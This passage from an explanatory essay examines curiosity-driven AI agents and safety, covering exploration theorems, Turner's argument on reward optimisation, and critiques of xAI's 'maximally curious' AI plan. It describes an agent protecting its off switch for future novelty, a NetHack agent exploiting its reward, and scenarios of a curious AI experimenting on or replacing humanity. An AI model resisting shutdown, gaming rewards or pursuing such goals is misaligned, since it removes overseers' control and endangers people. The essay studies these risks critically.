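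(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring.

The theorem also counts against the premise about staying on. An agent that explores without limit eventually destroys itself or becomes unable to destroy itself, so an agent that protects itself has to leave some things untried.

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, but the agent never has to try something just because nobody has tried it before.

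That safety has a drawback if the system is meant to find things no mentor would think of. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) discuss this problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They ask whether people can productively and predictably control the creativity of open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. Tight limits on what a search may try will exclude some dangerous results, but also some of the surprising ones that make the search worth running.

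### What a trained agent takes with it

The argument so far applies to agents that maximise novelty by definition. Turner, the power-seeking theorem's lead author, has argued that we should not assume that training on a novelty bonus produces such an agent.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would qualify if it gave up pizza for the reward signal alone. Turner argues that training on a reward doesn't by itself make an agent value that reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those might be a liking for pizza, a habit of walking toward the kitchen, or something else.

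For example, prediction error affected how training changed the policy of the curious *Pong* agents, but it was not one of the policy's inputs. Such a policy could become very good at keeping a ball in play without representing surprise.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning in a model of the world. These methods include PPO, which trained many of the agents in these cases. The robot arm with four blocks and the empowerment agent in the block world were planners, and they did pursue their intrinsic reward, but only because they used its formula in choosing their actions.

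Turner's argument doesn't rule out a policy that pursues reward, even for policy-gradient methods. One reply is that people choose training methods by how much reward the resulting agents collect, and enough of this selection might favour policies that represent reward and aim for it. Another is that the reward is still some evidence, though not conclusive, of what an agent will pursue.

Exploits are weaker evidence against Turner's view than they may seem. The *NetHack* agent that hallucinated its Oracle found an unintended way to earn reward, but it could have done so by learning a routine of eating a mold and waiting, without caring about the reward signal.

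A tendency to disrupt could also carry over to new environments even if the agent does not value reward itself. The best evidence for this is the frozen policy in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, which helped agents interact with objects in environments where they received no bonus for doing so. However, the *Super Mario Bros.* agents with random features lost their advantage when the colours changed from day to night, so learned habits can also depend on details unrelated to novelty.

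The full argument needs an agent that learns to want novelty and also plans for it. To protect its off switch for the sake of future novelty, an agent has to represent that future and plan for it, and a habit of touching unfamiliar objects gives it no reason to do so. The planners in these experiments pursued novelty but did not acquire that aim through training, while the trained policies acquired habits that may not involve an aim at all. More capable systems might both learn the aim and plan for it, but the experiments on games and robots contain no clear example.

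Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers a similar difficulty for Omohundro's theory, that human motivations are messy. If trained agents' motivations turn out to be more like people's than like a chess robot's, predictions based on a single goal will be less reliable.

### Curiosity as a plan for safety

Elon Musk argued the opposite when he launched the AI company xAI in 2023. He said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be good for people, because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

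The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. He argues that a curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might lose interest in people once it had learned enough about them. It might also find people less interesting than simulations, or than some other creature that it could put in our place.

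An invented example shows how much depends on the alternatives. The table gives the total discounted novelty of four plans under two discount factors.

| Plan | Novelty per step | Total, γ = 0.99 | Total, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch a lifeless planet | 0.01 forever | 1 | 10 |
| Leave people alone and watch | 1 forever | 100 | 1,000 |
| Experiment on people until none are left | 5 for 50 steps, then 0 | 197 | 244 |
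| Replace people with something more interesting | 2 forever | 200 | 2,000 |

Musk compares people with a lifeless planet, and people are easily the more interesting of the two. Patience also helps protect people, because the more patient agent prefers watching them to using them up. But even the more patient agent doesn't leave people alone if it can make something more interesting, and a maximally curious agent would look for ways to do that.

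Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to have one particular kind of curiosity. An AI rewarded for curious-seeming behaviour might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. Or it might prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex. Experiments have produced small counterparts of both examples. Rhinehart and colleagues' agents stopped objects from moving when their reward favoured certainty, and a television with random channels slowed curious agents in a maze. Alexander recommends first building AI that follows orders, because its owner can still tell it to stop. He admits that the scenarios are "a bit overdramatic".

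In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Musk, who has since restated the plan, as saying that an AI curious about the universe would want to know where humanity will go, and so would want humanity to continue. Mowshowitz objects that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Musk also argued that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same, and Mowshowitz replies that an AI could make them different. Musk said he doesn't expect people to control AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are.

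*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes similar objections to xAI's goal of a truth-seeking AI. It argues that training for truth-seeking doesn't reliably make an AI care about truth, and that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because free and healthy people are not an efficient means of producing truths. To illustrate the training problem, it cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after being instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The episode shows how an instruction can misfire, but it provides little evidence about curiosity, because the instruction didn't ask for it.

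The experiments offer Musk's view a little support. The surprise-maximising agent let the butterflies fly, and Rhinehart and colleagues' information-gain agents mostly watched moving objects without interfering. But those agents could only watch, catch or stop objects that were already there, and could not create more interesting ones.
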